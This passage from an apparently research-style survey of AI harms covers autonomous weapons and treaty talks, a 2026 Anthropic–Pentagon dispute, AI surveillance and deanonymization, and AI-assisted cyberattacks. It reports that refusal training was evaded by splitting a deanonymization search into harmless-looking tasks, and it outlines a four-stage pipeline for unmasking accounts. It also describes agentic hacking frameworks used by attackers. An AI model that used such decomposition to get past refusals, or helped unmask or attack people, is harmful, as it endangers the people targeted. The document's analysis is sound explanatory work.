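A country could manufacture enough drones for a very large attack. In Noetel's survey, described earlier, a catastrophe meant about a million deaths. If one drone in ten killed someone, that would take ten million drones. In 2024 Ukraine's president said his country could build four million a year, and at that rate ten million would take two and a half years. Transporting and launching so many drones against an opponent who shoots back would be much harder. The danger therefore seems greatest for people without air defences, such as a minority attacked by its own government.

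### The same mistake in every weapon

Different soldiers tend to make different mistakes, but ten thousand drones running the same software share its flaws. Suppose that a program misidentifies 1 percent of its targets. Over 10,000 attacks it would make 100 mistakes, as many as soldiers with the same error rate would make. But if the flaw appears only in certain conditions, such as fresh snow or an unfamiliar type of ambulance, most of those mistakes could happen in a single morning, before anyone notices the problem.

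In an early example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, human control failed to stop an error by the Patriot, an American air-defence system. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, partly because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had learned to trust the system. If they had waited, it would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

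Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could eventually distinguish civilians from soldiers better than frightened, exhausted people do. A drone can wait for a clearer view because it has no life to protect, and engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every unit at once. This argument is strong when conditions resemble those in which the software was tested, but in war they often don't, because the enemy deliberately changes how its soldiers and vehicles look. Independent researchers also rarely see the error rates, so they can seldom compare software with soldiers on the same task.

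### Escalation at machine speed

If two hostile states have armed drones patrolling opposite sides of a border, a navigation fault could send one side's drones across. The other side's software could classify this as an attack and fire. The first side's software would then detect the shots and strike the launchers, triggering a larger automatic response. Every step would follow rules that some commander approved, but the commanders may not learn of the first shot until several exchanges later. Each side would be safer if both slowed their automatic responses, but neither wants to respond more slowly than the other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this competitive pressure in their "AI race" category.

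The evidence that autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation comes mostly from wargames. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A wargame with invented forces can show that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

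Some evidence suggests that unmanned weapons can also make escalation less likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that the 150 deaths he had been told to expect were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Had the aircraft carried a crew, the pressure to retaliate would have been greater. Armies can also confine autonomous weapons to a small area or a short period, and they have good reason to, since no government wants its software to start a war. But Trump had hours to change his mind, and he would not have had them if a system had retaliated automatically. The risk therefore depends less on how many autonomous weapons two rivals own than on whether they let those weapons return fire without human approval.

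### The treaty talks after the 2026 deadline

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on binding rules. In September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that agreement was already in doubt.

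The deadline passed without negotiations. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Before the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations, according to ABC News. Geo News reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

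*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text grew weaker. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but this is the most detailed account available. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Around midnight on Friday, supporters retreated in several steps to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they offered to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

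The difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate" matters because states have not settled whether the result will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also described the glass as half full or half empty. Campaigners called it a delay of two more years. A diplomat quoted by Geo News said that a binding protocol "remains a possibility" and that the new mandate is short.

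States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage sales and make their use less acceptable, but it would probably not bind the armies most likely to fight a large automated war.

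### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Without a treaty, the terms on which companies sell AI to armies are one of the few remaining limits on autonomous weapons. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tested how effective such terms can be. The facts come largely from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists what neither side contested.

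American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and the government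 ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems.

Fox News reports that the Department said publicly it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. So the two sides may have disagreed less about what to build in 2026 than about who should decide later. "All lawful uses" is broad because no treaty prohibits autonomous weapons, and neither does Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

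On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

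The rulings apply different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the Washington majority held that the company's motives did not matter. The dissenting judge thought "manipulate" should mean deliberate deception, not the open enforcement of a contract.

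The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once the Department has it. The appeals majority stressed that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Department cannot keep using old versions forever. Both points are correct, so a supplier could not stop a weapon during a battle but could influence what next year's model refuses to do.

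The record on actual military use is sparse. The Department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the appeals record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The California court noted that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. The court also noted that the record does not explain the executive's concern.

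Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018. Whatever the court decides, one supplier's terms are a weak barrier to autonomous weapons when other suppliers will accept different ones. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A small drone that recognises vehicles needs only a compact image-recognition program, not a large language model, so the leading AI companies may have no control over it.

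### What a forecaster cannot know

A forecaster could estimate the chance that autonomous weapons kill a million people in the next ten years by multiplying three probabilities, each conditional on the one before: that two armies that both rely on such weapons go to war, that they let the weapons attack freely, and that this leads to a million deaths that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose reasonable people put these at 5 to 15 percent, 30 to 80 percent, and 2 to 20 percent. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.03 percent, and multiplying the high ones gives 2.4 percent, which is 80 times as much. The numbers are invented, but none of the ranges is unusually wide.

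More information would narrow some of the uncertainties about autonomous weapons, but armies keep much of that information secret. They do not publish how often their software misidentifies targets, or whether a drone that loses contact will attack anyway. They may also change such settings within days of a war starting, so even accurate peacetime intelligence could mislead. Experts who rank military systems among the possible causes of AI harm also lack this information.

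Historical base rates give some idea of how often states go to war, but wars between major military powers are rare, and none has involved large autonomous forces on both sides. When the next one starts depends on decisions that a few leaders may not have made yet.

The speed at which autonomous weapons will spread is also hard to predict. Targeting software can be copied as quickly as any other file, and many small drones use ordinary commercial parts, whereas aircraft carriers take years to build and other states can count them. Export controls may slow the trade in the best sensors and processors, but they cannot recall leaked software. An armed group might therefore acquire a crude autonomous weapon long before it could obtain a reliable one.

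It is much easier to forecast whether CCW members will adopt a legally binding protocol by the end of 2028 than how many people autonomous weapons will have killed by then. The protocol question has a clear resolution criterion, and Russia's veto is a good reason to give adoption a low probability. The question about deaths has no such criterion, because often only the army that launched a drone can find out whether a person or a program chose its target.

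## Loss of privacy and state surveillance

Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* points out that the Lavender system described earlier needed data on the whole population of Gaza. Police forces and intelligence agencies elsewhere gather similar data for less deadly purposes, as do companies and private individuals. AI clearly makes this cheaper, but how much freedom people lose as a result is much less certain.

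### From collection to action

Surveillance has four steps: collection, linking, analysis and action. Suppose a government wants to know who organised a protest. It first collects camera footage, phone locations and public posts, then links the records that concern the same person. In an example from *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), someone connects a TikTok account to an online shop to get a discount, and an agency that buys the shop's data can then match the account to a name and perhaps a home address. Next, someone has to read the posts and work out who planned the protest and who only attended. Finally, the government acts, for instance by arresting the organisers.

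Governments automated much of the collection of surveillance data long ago, but they still needed people to analyse it. Computers could search for keywords but could not follow a conversation. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting communications data on a huge scale. According to Ball, who reported on the revelations, the only success the agency could show Congress was catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. The agency was collecting far more than it could analyse. Similarly, London has cameras throughout the city, but nobody watches most of the footage.

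Language models can do much of the reading that surveillance requires. Enforcement may also become automatic. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, Schneier (2026) expects systems that work like speed cameras, detecting violations of any rule a government chooses and fining people on the spot.

### The cost of reading everything

An adult says roughly 15,000 words aloud a day, so a million adults produce about 15 billion. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. Reading everything would therefore take 125,000 full-time readers, or one for every eight people watched. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of 16 million.

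Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Three words make about four tokens, so the same text comes to 20 billion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read it all for $2,000 a day, or 73 cents per person per year. Google charged that price in 2025 for text fed into Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smallest models. Prices change often, and leading models cost far more. Even at $5 per million tokens, reading the text would cost $100,000 a day, compared with $12.5 million for 125,000 human readers earning $100 a day.

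This sum leaves out the cost of obtaining the text. Most people write far fewer than 15,000 words a day, so the government would also have to record and transcribe speech. End-to-end encryption hides messages from everyone except the sender and recipients, but an informer in a group chat can read them. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that win activists' trust and join their private groups.

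The calculation also leaves out storage, linking, the reports the model writes, and the work of checking them. Suppose that 100 of the million people are planning violence, and that each day the model flags 90 of them along with 0.1 percent of everyone else. About 1,000 of the 1,090 people flagged would be innocent. If each false alarm took an hour to check, the checking would occupy 125 officers full time. That is a serious burden for a police force looking for terrorists, but a government that only wants its critics to feel watched may not check at all.

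### Unmasking anonymous accounts

Language models can also infer facts that people never state. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could guess traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, with its first guess right up to 85 percent of the time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also work out who the person was.

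Researchers tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

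These users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to stay anonymous. A smaller test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers judged nine of those names correct but could not fully verify them.

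To search larger groups, Lermen and colleagues built a system with four stages:

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that a computer can quickly find the most similar ones.
3. Models compare the closest candidates and pick the likeliest match.
4. A model rates its confidence, and the system gives an answer only above a chosen threshold.

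The researchers used this system to match LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the threshold so that nine in ten answers were right, it found about 55 percent of the matching accounts. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1 percent. A larger pool gave people only modest protection. The system found 68 percent in a pool of 1,000, and the researchers estimate that it would still find about 45 percent in a pool of a million.

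People who post less are harder to identify. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the system matched only 3 percent of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, but 48 percent of those with ten or more. Almost all the tests also assumed that the right person was in the pool of candidates. In a real search, many people would be missing from the pool, so more of the system's answers would be wrong.

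At $1 to $4 per account, a government could try to unmask 100,000 critics for at most $400,000. If the agent made mistakes as often as it did with the Hacker News users, it would put the wrong name to about 7,400 accounts. The people wrongly named could face questioning or arrest for something a stranger wrote.

### Stalkers, data brokers and chat logs

In the LinkedIn test, the researchers started with a known person and looked for that person's hidden account, as a stalker or an abusive former partner might. Someone with a single target can easily afford $4 and probably knows details that the researchers' agent did not. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but this training is a weak barrier. Li, an earlier researcher, got around it by splitting the search into harmless-looking tasks, and Lermen and colleagues identified scientists without needing to split the search.

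Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, sell records of where phones have been. These records often omit names, but that offers little protection. Research cited by Lermen and colleagues found that four places, with the times a person was there, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone data. A buyer who knows where someone lives and works already has two of those places.

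Chat logs may reveal even more, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. Deleting the user's name still leaves a long text about one person, which is what these methods exploit. In November 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers suing it over copyright. The publishers had no obvious reason to identify the users, but a blackmailer who stole the files would have one.

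### What governments do now

In the United States, much of the documented use involves immigration enforcement. Karpa writes in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents scan people's faces with a phone app and obtain health records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* describes a 2025 programme, reportedly called "Catch and Revoke", that used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts. Epstein (2026) writes in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that companies such as Palantir combine Americans' personal data into large government databases. Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which is campaigning for a state privacy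 law.

Much less is public about how American military and intelligence agencies use language models. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use commercial models to monitor Americans. Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two sticking points in its dispute with the Pentagon.

British police are expanding live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police have run trials at stations and shopping centres, and polling reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) found that most Londoners have concerns. In May 2026 the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to police plans to use the technology at protests. In August it joined seven other organisations in asking Nottinghamshire's police to halt a planned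 roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). Privacy International thinks that British intelligence agencies probably use AI to map relationships and predict movements, but it had to infer this from leaks, procurement notices and public statements.

China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier, or about one for every 2.3 people. If each guard could watch 20 screens, watching them all around the clock in three shifts would take 90 million guards. Facial recognition software makes such a network usable. There is weaker evidence that Chinese agencies use language models for surveillance. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance tools. One user asked for a proposal for a system that would check travel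 bookings against police records to track Uyghurs. These requests are evidence of interest in such tools, but they don't show whether anyone built them.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest. Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not isolate its effect. The study therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. If facial recognition suppresses protest, weather that usually goes with unrest should lead to less unrest where police already have the technology.

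Where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller, and where they had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other parts of local government. This fits the idea that analysis was the bottleneck. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers afterwards, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

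This result calls for caution, partly because the purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, were not random. Police forces that bought it may have changed in other ways too. The researchers tested several other explanations, including police hiring and local leaders' career ambitions, and none accounted for the result. But the basic estimate is only weakly statistically significant. The counts of unrest come largely from news reports, which officials can censor, although the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

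The study also found that repression helped the industry. Two years after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software, some of it for commercial customers, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments may therefore be able to buy tools that Chinese police paid to develop.

### Chilling effects

Surveillance can have a chilling effect even if the authorities never act on it, because people may avoid lawful activities for fear of what might happen if someone is watching. Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell significantly after the Snowden revelations. Marthews and Tucker found a similar drop in sensitive Google searches across 41 countries. Both studies compared behaviour before and after a single event, so other changes at the time may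 have played a part.

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 827 Swiss internet users. Nineteen times over six weeks, participants read a news article on a sensitive subject, and a random draw decided whether it mentioned the tracking of people's data. For example, one version of an article reported on abortion bans in American states, while the other described women deleting period-tracking apps because of such bans. Reading about tracking lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion online by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. It also made them somewhat less willing to search for information or disclose personal details.

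These effects are small, but the treatment was also small. Participants already felt watched without the tracking articles, scoring about 3.7 out of 5, and the articles raised that score by less than 0.1 points. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a reminder and could not compare life under surveillance with life without it. People who happened to receive more reminders over the six weeks did not become clearly more guarded overall, which is weak evidence against the effects building up quickly.

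Interviews with people who have been targets of surveillance suggest much larger effects. Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 44 opposition politicians, activists and journalists in Uganda and Zimbabwe for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023). Many censored themselves. People avoided anyone they thought the state was watching, and groups found it harder to organise because members no longer trusted one another.

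Murray and Fussey then worked with Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, on a study that gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists across 84 states. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that some withdrew from public life, while others switched to encrypted messages or softened their language. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) adds that organisations spent scarce money on digital security, and that some deleted their websites to protect staff. Those that became less visible risked losing donors.

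The researchers chose these participants because they were known or likely targets of government surveillance, so the interviews cannot show how common such effects are among ordinary citizens. But a movement can fail even if its organisers are the only people who give up.

Fear can also push people to act. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law took effect. They found no direct chilling of political expression, and government opponents who feared the law more were more politically active. In *Chilling Effects*, Schneier and Penney (2026) point to the protests in Minnesota and the "No Kings" rallies as resistance to intimidation, though they think such resistance would have to become routine to work in the long run. In *Making tangible the long-term harm linked to the chilling effects*, Rautenberg and Murray (2024) worry more about a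 slow drift toward mainstream behaviour, which a six-week experiment would not detect.

### Public safety and legal limits

Police argue that facial recognition finds people they need to find. In two six-hour operations in Peterborough in 2026, officers scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of almost 580 people. The system raised ten alerts, nine of them correct, as McMillan (2026) reports in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*. In 2019 police in South Wales scanned more than 50,000 faces and identified nine people for arrest, according to Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest*. Both forces found roughly one person for every 6,000 faces. Police in Delhi made the largest claim, saying in 2018 that facial recognition had identified 3,000 missing children in four days.

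Finding a missing child or a dangerous offender is valuable, and one false alert in 56,534 scans is a good result. At that rate, scanning 9 million faces a day, about the population of London, would produce around 160 false alerts a day. But one error is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and a longer watchlist would probably produce more false alerts. These figures also don't measure how many of the people found with the cameras would have been found without them. Comparing similar towns with and without the cameras would give a better estimate of that.

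Legal limits vary widely. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act does not cover national security. Britain has no law specifically on police facial recognition, but a minister has promised one, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Cambridgeshire's police, who ran the Peterborough operations, say they automatically delete the faces of people who trigger no alert, and delete other images within 24 hours.

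In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) calls this the commercial data loophole. The loophole matters more now that a model can search a purchased database for patterns that no analyst would have had time to find. Patel argues that language models also weaken the rules that protect Americans when agencies spy on foreigners. For example, a rule against searching for one American's name offers little protection if a model can summarise everyone's messages.

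### Why this harm is hard to measure

Agencies keep most of their surveillance secret. People often do not know they are being watched, so they cannot report it to researchers or challenge it in court. Romero found that secrecy about the links between governments and private suppliers makes lawsuits especially difficult.

The harm from surveillance consists largely of things people do not do. Nobody can count the meetings organisers never called or the articles journalists never wrote. Researchers can ask people whether they held back, but must take their word for it. Murray and colleagues argue that this difficulty biases court decisions, because an agency can describe the plots it has stopped while its opponents can only point to an uncertain effect on society.

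Finally, a surveillance system can operate for years with little harm and then become dangerous under a different government. Before 1940, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes, and the German occupiers then used them to find Jews. Software that flags unusual behaviour carries the same risk because, as Privacy International notes, those in power define what is normal and can quickly change the definition.

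Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance each year of getting a government that would use its stored data against critics. The chance of getting at least one such government over 20 years is about 33 percent, even if the present government behaves perfectly. The 2 percent is invented, and forecasts of democratic backsliding could supply a better figure. The damage would also depend on which records still existed. The Cambridgeshire police would have deleted their images of passers-by long before, but a data broker might still be selling years of records of people's movements.

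## Cyberattacks and failures of shared infrastructure

Stored data can harm people even if its owner never misuses it, because someone else may steal it. Between April and mid-October 2026, businesses in Japan reported breaches affecting a total of about 260 million people, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The total is about twice Japan's population because many people's data leaked more than once. Attackers can also shut down services, which does the most damage when many organisations depend on the same one. AI contributed to the rise in attacks during autumn 2026, but how much is unclear. By early December, no attack known to involve AI had cut off a country's power, water or payments for long.

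### Cheaper and faster attacks

An attacker has to choose a target, find a weakness in its systems, break in, and steal data or lock the computers until the victim pays a ransom. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI for parts of this work by the end of 2025. That November, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for important decisions.

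Automation changes which targets are worth attacking. To use invented figures, suppose a specialist charges $1,000 to probe one organisation, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each success costs $100,000, so only large companies are worth attacking. If software can make an attempt for $10 and succeeds half as often, each success costs $2,000, and a dental practice or a small town becomes a worthwhile target. Even software that fails more often than a specialist could therefore greatly increase the number of attacks.

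Attackers' speed matters because software makers repair flaws by publishing a patch, which every user then has to install. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a faulty program, and each week after the patch's release, half of those still unprotected install it. About 500 organisations will still be exposed if attackers take 30 days from the release to work out how to exploit the flaw, compared with about 9,100 if they take one day.

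### The same skills in defence

Defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some they had not planted. By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave these figures in a speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

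All those fixes create work for whoever has to install them. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* describes the NCSC's advice to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. A hospital may need to test each update and take equipment out of service to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the update to find the flaw it fixes.

Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders. An attacker's AI agent that fails against 99 targets can move on to the next, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payment server causes the kind of outage it was supposed to prevent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more for now, partly for this kind of reason. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders have no standard way to check the quality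 of AI security tools, which slows adoption where reliability is essential.

The balance could later shift toward defenders. Developers could use AI to rewrite old, insecure programs and remove flaws before release, which would reduce the need for patches. Futurescot reports that the NCSC also hopes AI agents will eventually search an organisation's systems for weaknesses and contain intruders in real time. These agents would help organisations that can afford and trust them, so small firms may remain exposed for longer.

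### From one supplier to hundreds of clients

On 7 October 2026, IDC Frontier, a Japanese cloud company owned by SoftBank, announced that a ransomware attack had disabled services for 495 companies and local governments. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) reports that one client, the frozen food distributor Nissui, had to stop shipments to 1,200 business partners, and that the websites of Ibaraki prefecture and its police headquarters went down. Most of Nissui's partners presumably had no contract with IDC Frontier and no way to check its security.

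A data breach can also harm many organisations at once when one supplier holds records for many clients. A breach at the technology company Scala Communications exposed 220,000 customer records from Daiwa Securities and 100,000 from the watchmaker Citizen. An intrusion at another company, Arcadia, affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 municipalities that use its disaster alert systems. A minister then told local governments to have more than one way to send warnings. An attack that disabled such a system during an earthquake could lead to deaths, even if the attackers only wanted money.

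Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures can cause widespread damage without AI. In 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the US government's estimate. Shared systems can also fail without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Organisations that rely on the same AI model could likewise fail together. AI also makes it easier to find a vulnerable supplier, and how far the damage from an attack spreads then depends on the supplier's clients.

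Cryptography is shared even more widely than any supplier, since banks, shops and governments protect their data with the same few algorithms. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed breaking encryption among the tasks that AI systems lacked the skills to do. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and see no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their move to newer standards.

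### What changed between February and November 2026

When Bengio and colleagues published their review in February, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. AI agents lost track of long operations and could not recover from simple errors. The review called AI's effect on the overall number and severity of attacks uncertain. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had meanwhile recorded a jump in reported data breaches:

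| Period | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

METR's measurements show that AI agents had become much better at long tasks by then, but this improvement does not explain why the rise came in September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC mainly blames the spread of "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. Developers made them for security teams that test their own organisation's defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

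The most prominent framework, ARTEX, became available as open-source software in July 2026. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) dates the first known malicious use to August at the latest. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX against the European Commission in October. It was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but by then people had copies. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and security teams.

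In the effect chain, access probably changed more abruptly than capability. According to the NCSC, the frameworks exploit no new kinds of weakness and use tools that attackers could already get. They made those tools usable by people who had lacked the skill or patience for them. Someone who followed only the leading models' test scores might therefore have missed the most important event, the release of a free program.

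The NCSC seems to have needed time to recognise the rise in AI-assisted attacks. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but there was no comparable increase in attacks. On 3 November, Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, while experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. These statements can all be true if AI-assisted attacks increased sharply but remained a small share of the total. Investigations also take weeks, so some of the September attacks may not have been recognisable as AI-assisted until much later.

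### How much of the rise AI caused

The best evidence of AI's role comes from individual break-ins. ARTEX leaves recognisable traces, which the FBI has published along with 102 internet addresses (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Investigators can therefore identify AI in a particular incident without relying on trends. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). But the FBI describes only a "marked rise" and doesn't give the number of incidents.

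Better detection could explain part of the increase, as Bengio and colleagues warned in February. The frameworks try so many actions that defenders easily notice them, so AI-assisted attacks may make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks. After the FBI first issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, investigators who knew what to look for could attribute some incidents to AI that they would otherwise have attributed to people.

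The Japanese figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, reports only that many of the breaches are "thought to" involve AI. The regulator also counts reports, not attacks. If every client of a breached supplier reported separately, one intrusion like the one at Arcadia could account for hundreds of the 830 reports. A change in the law is unlikely to explain the figures, because companies have had to report serious breaches since 2022. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher.

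News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that the Japanese language used to protect companies from foreign hackers. Losing that protection might also explain why Japan suffered so badly, but not why the jump came in October 2026, since chatbots had been writing fluent Japanese for years.

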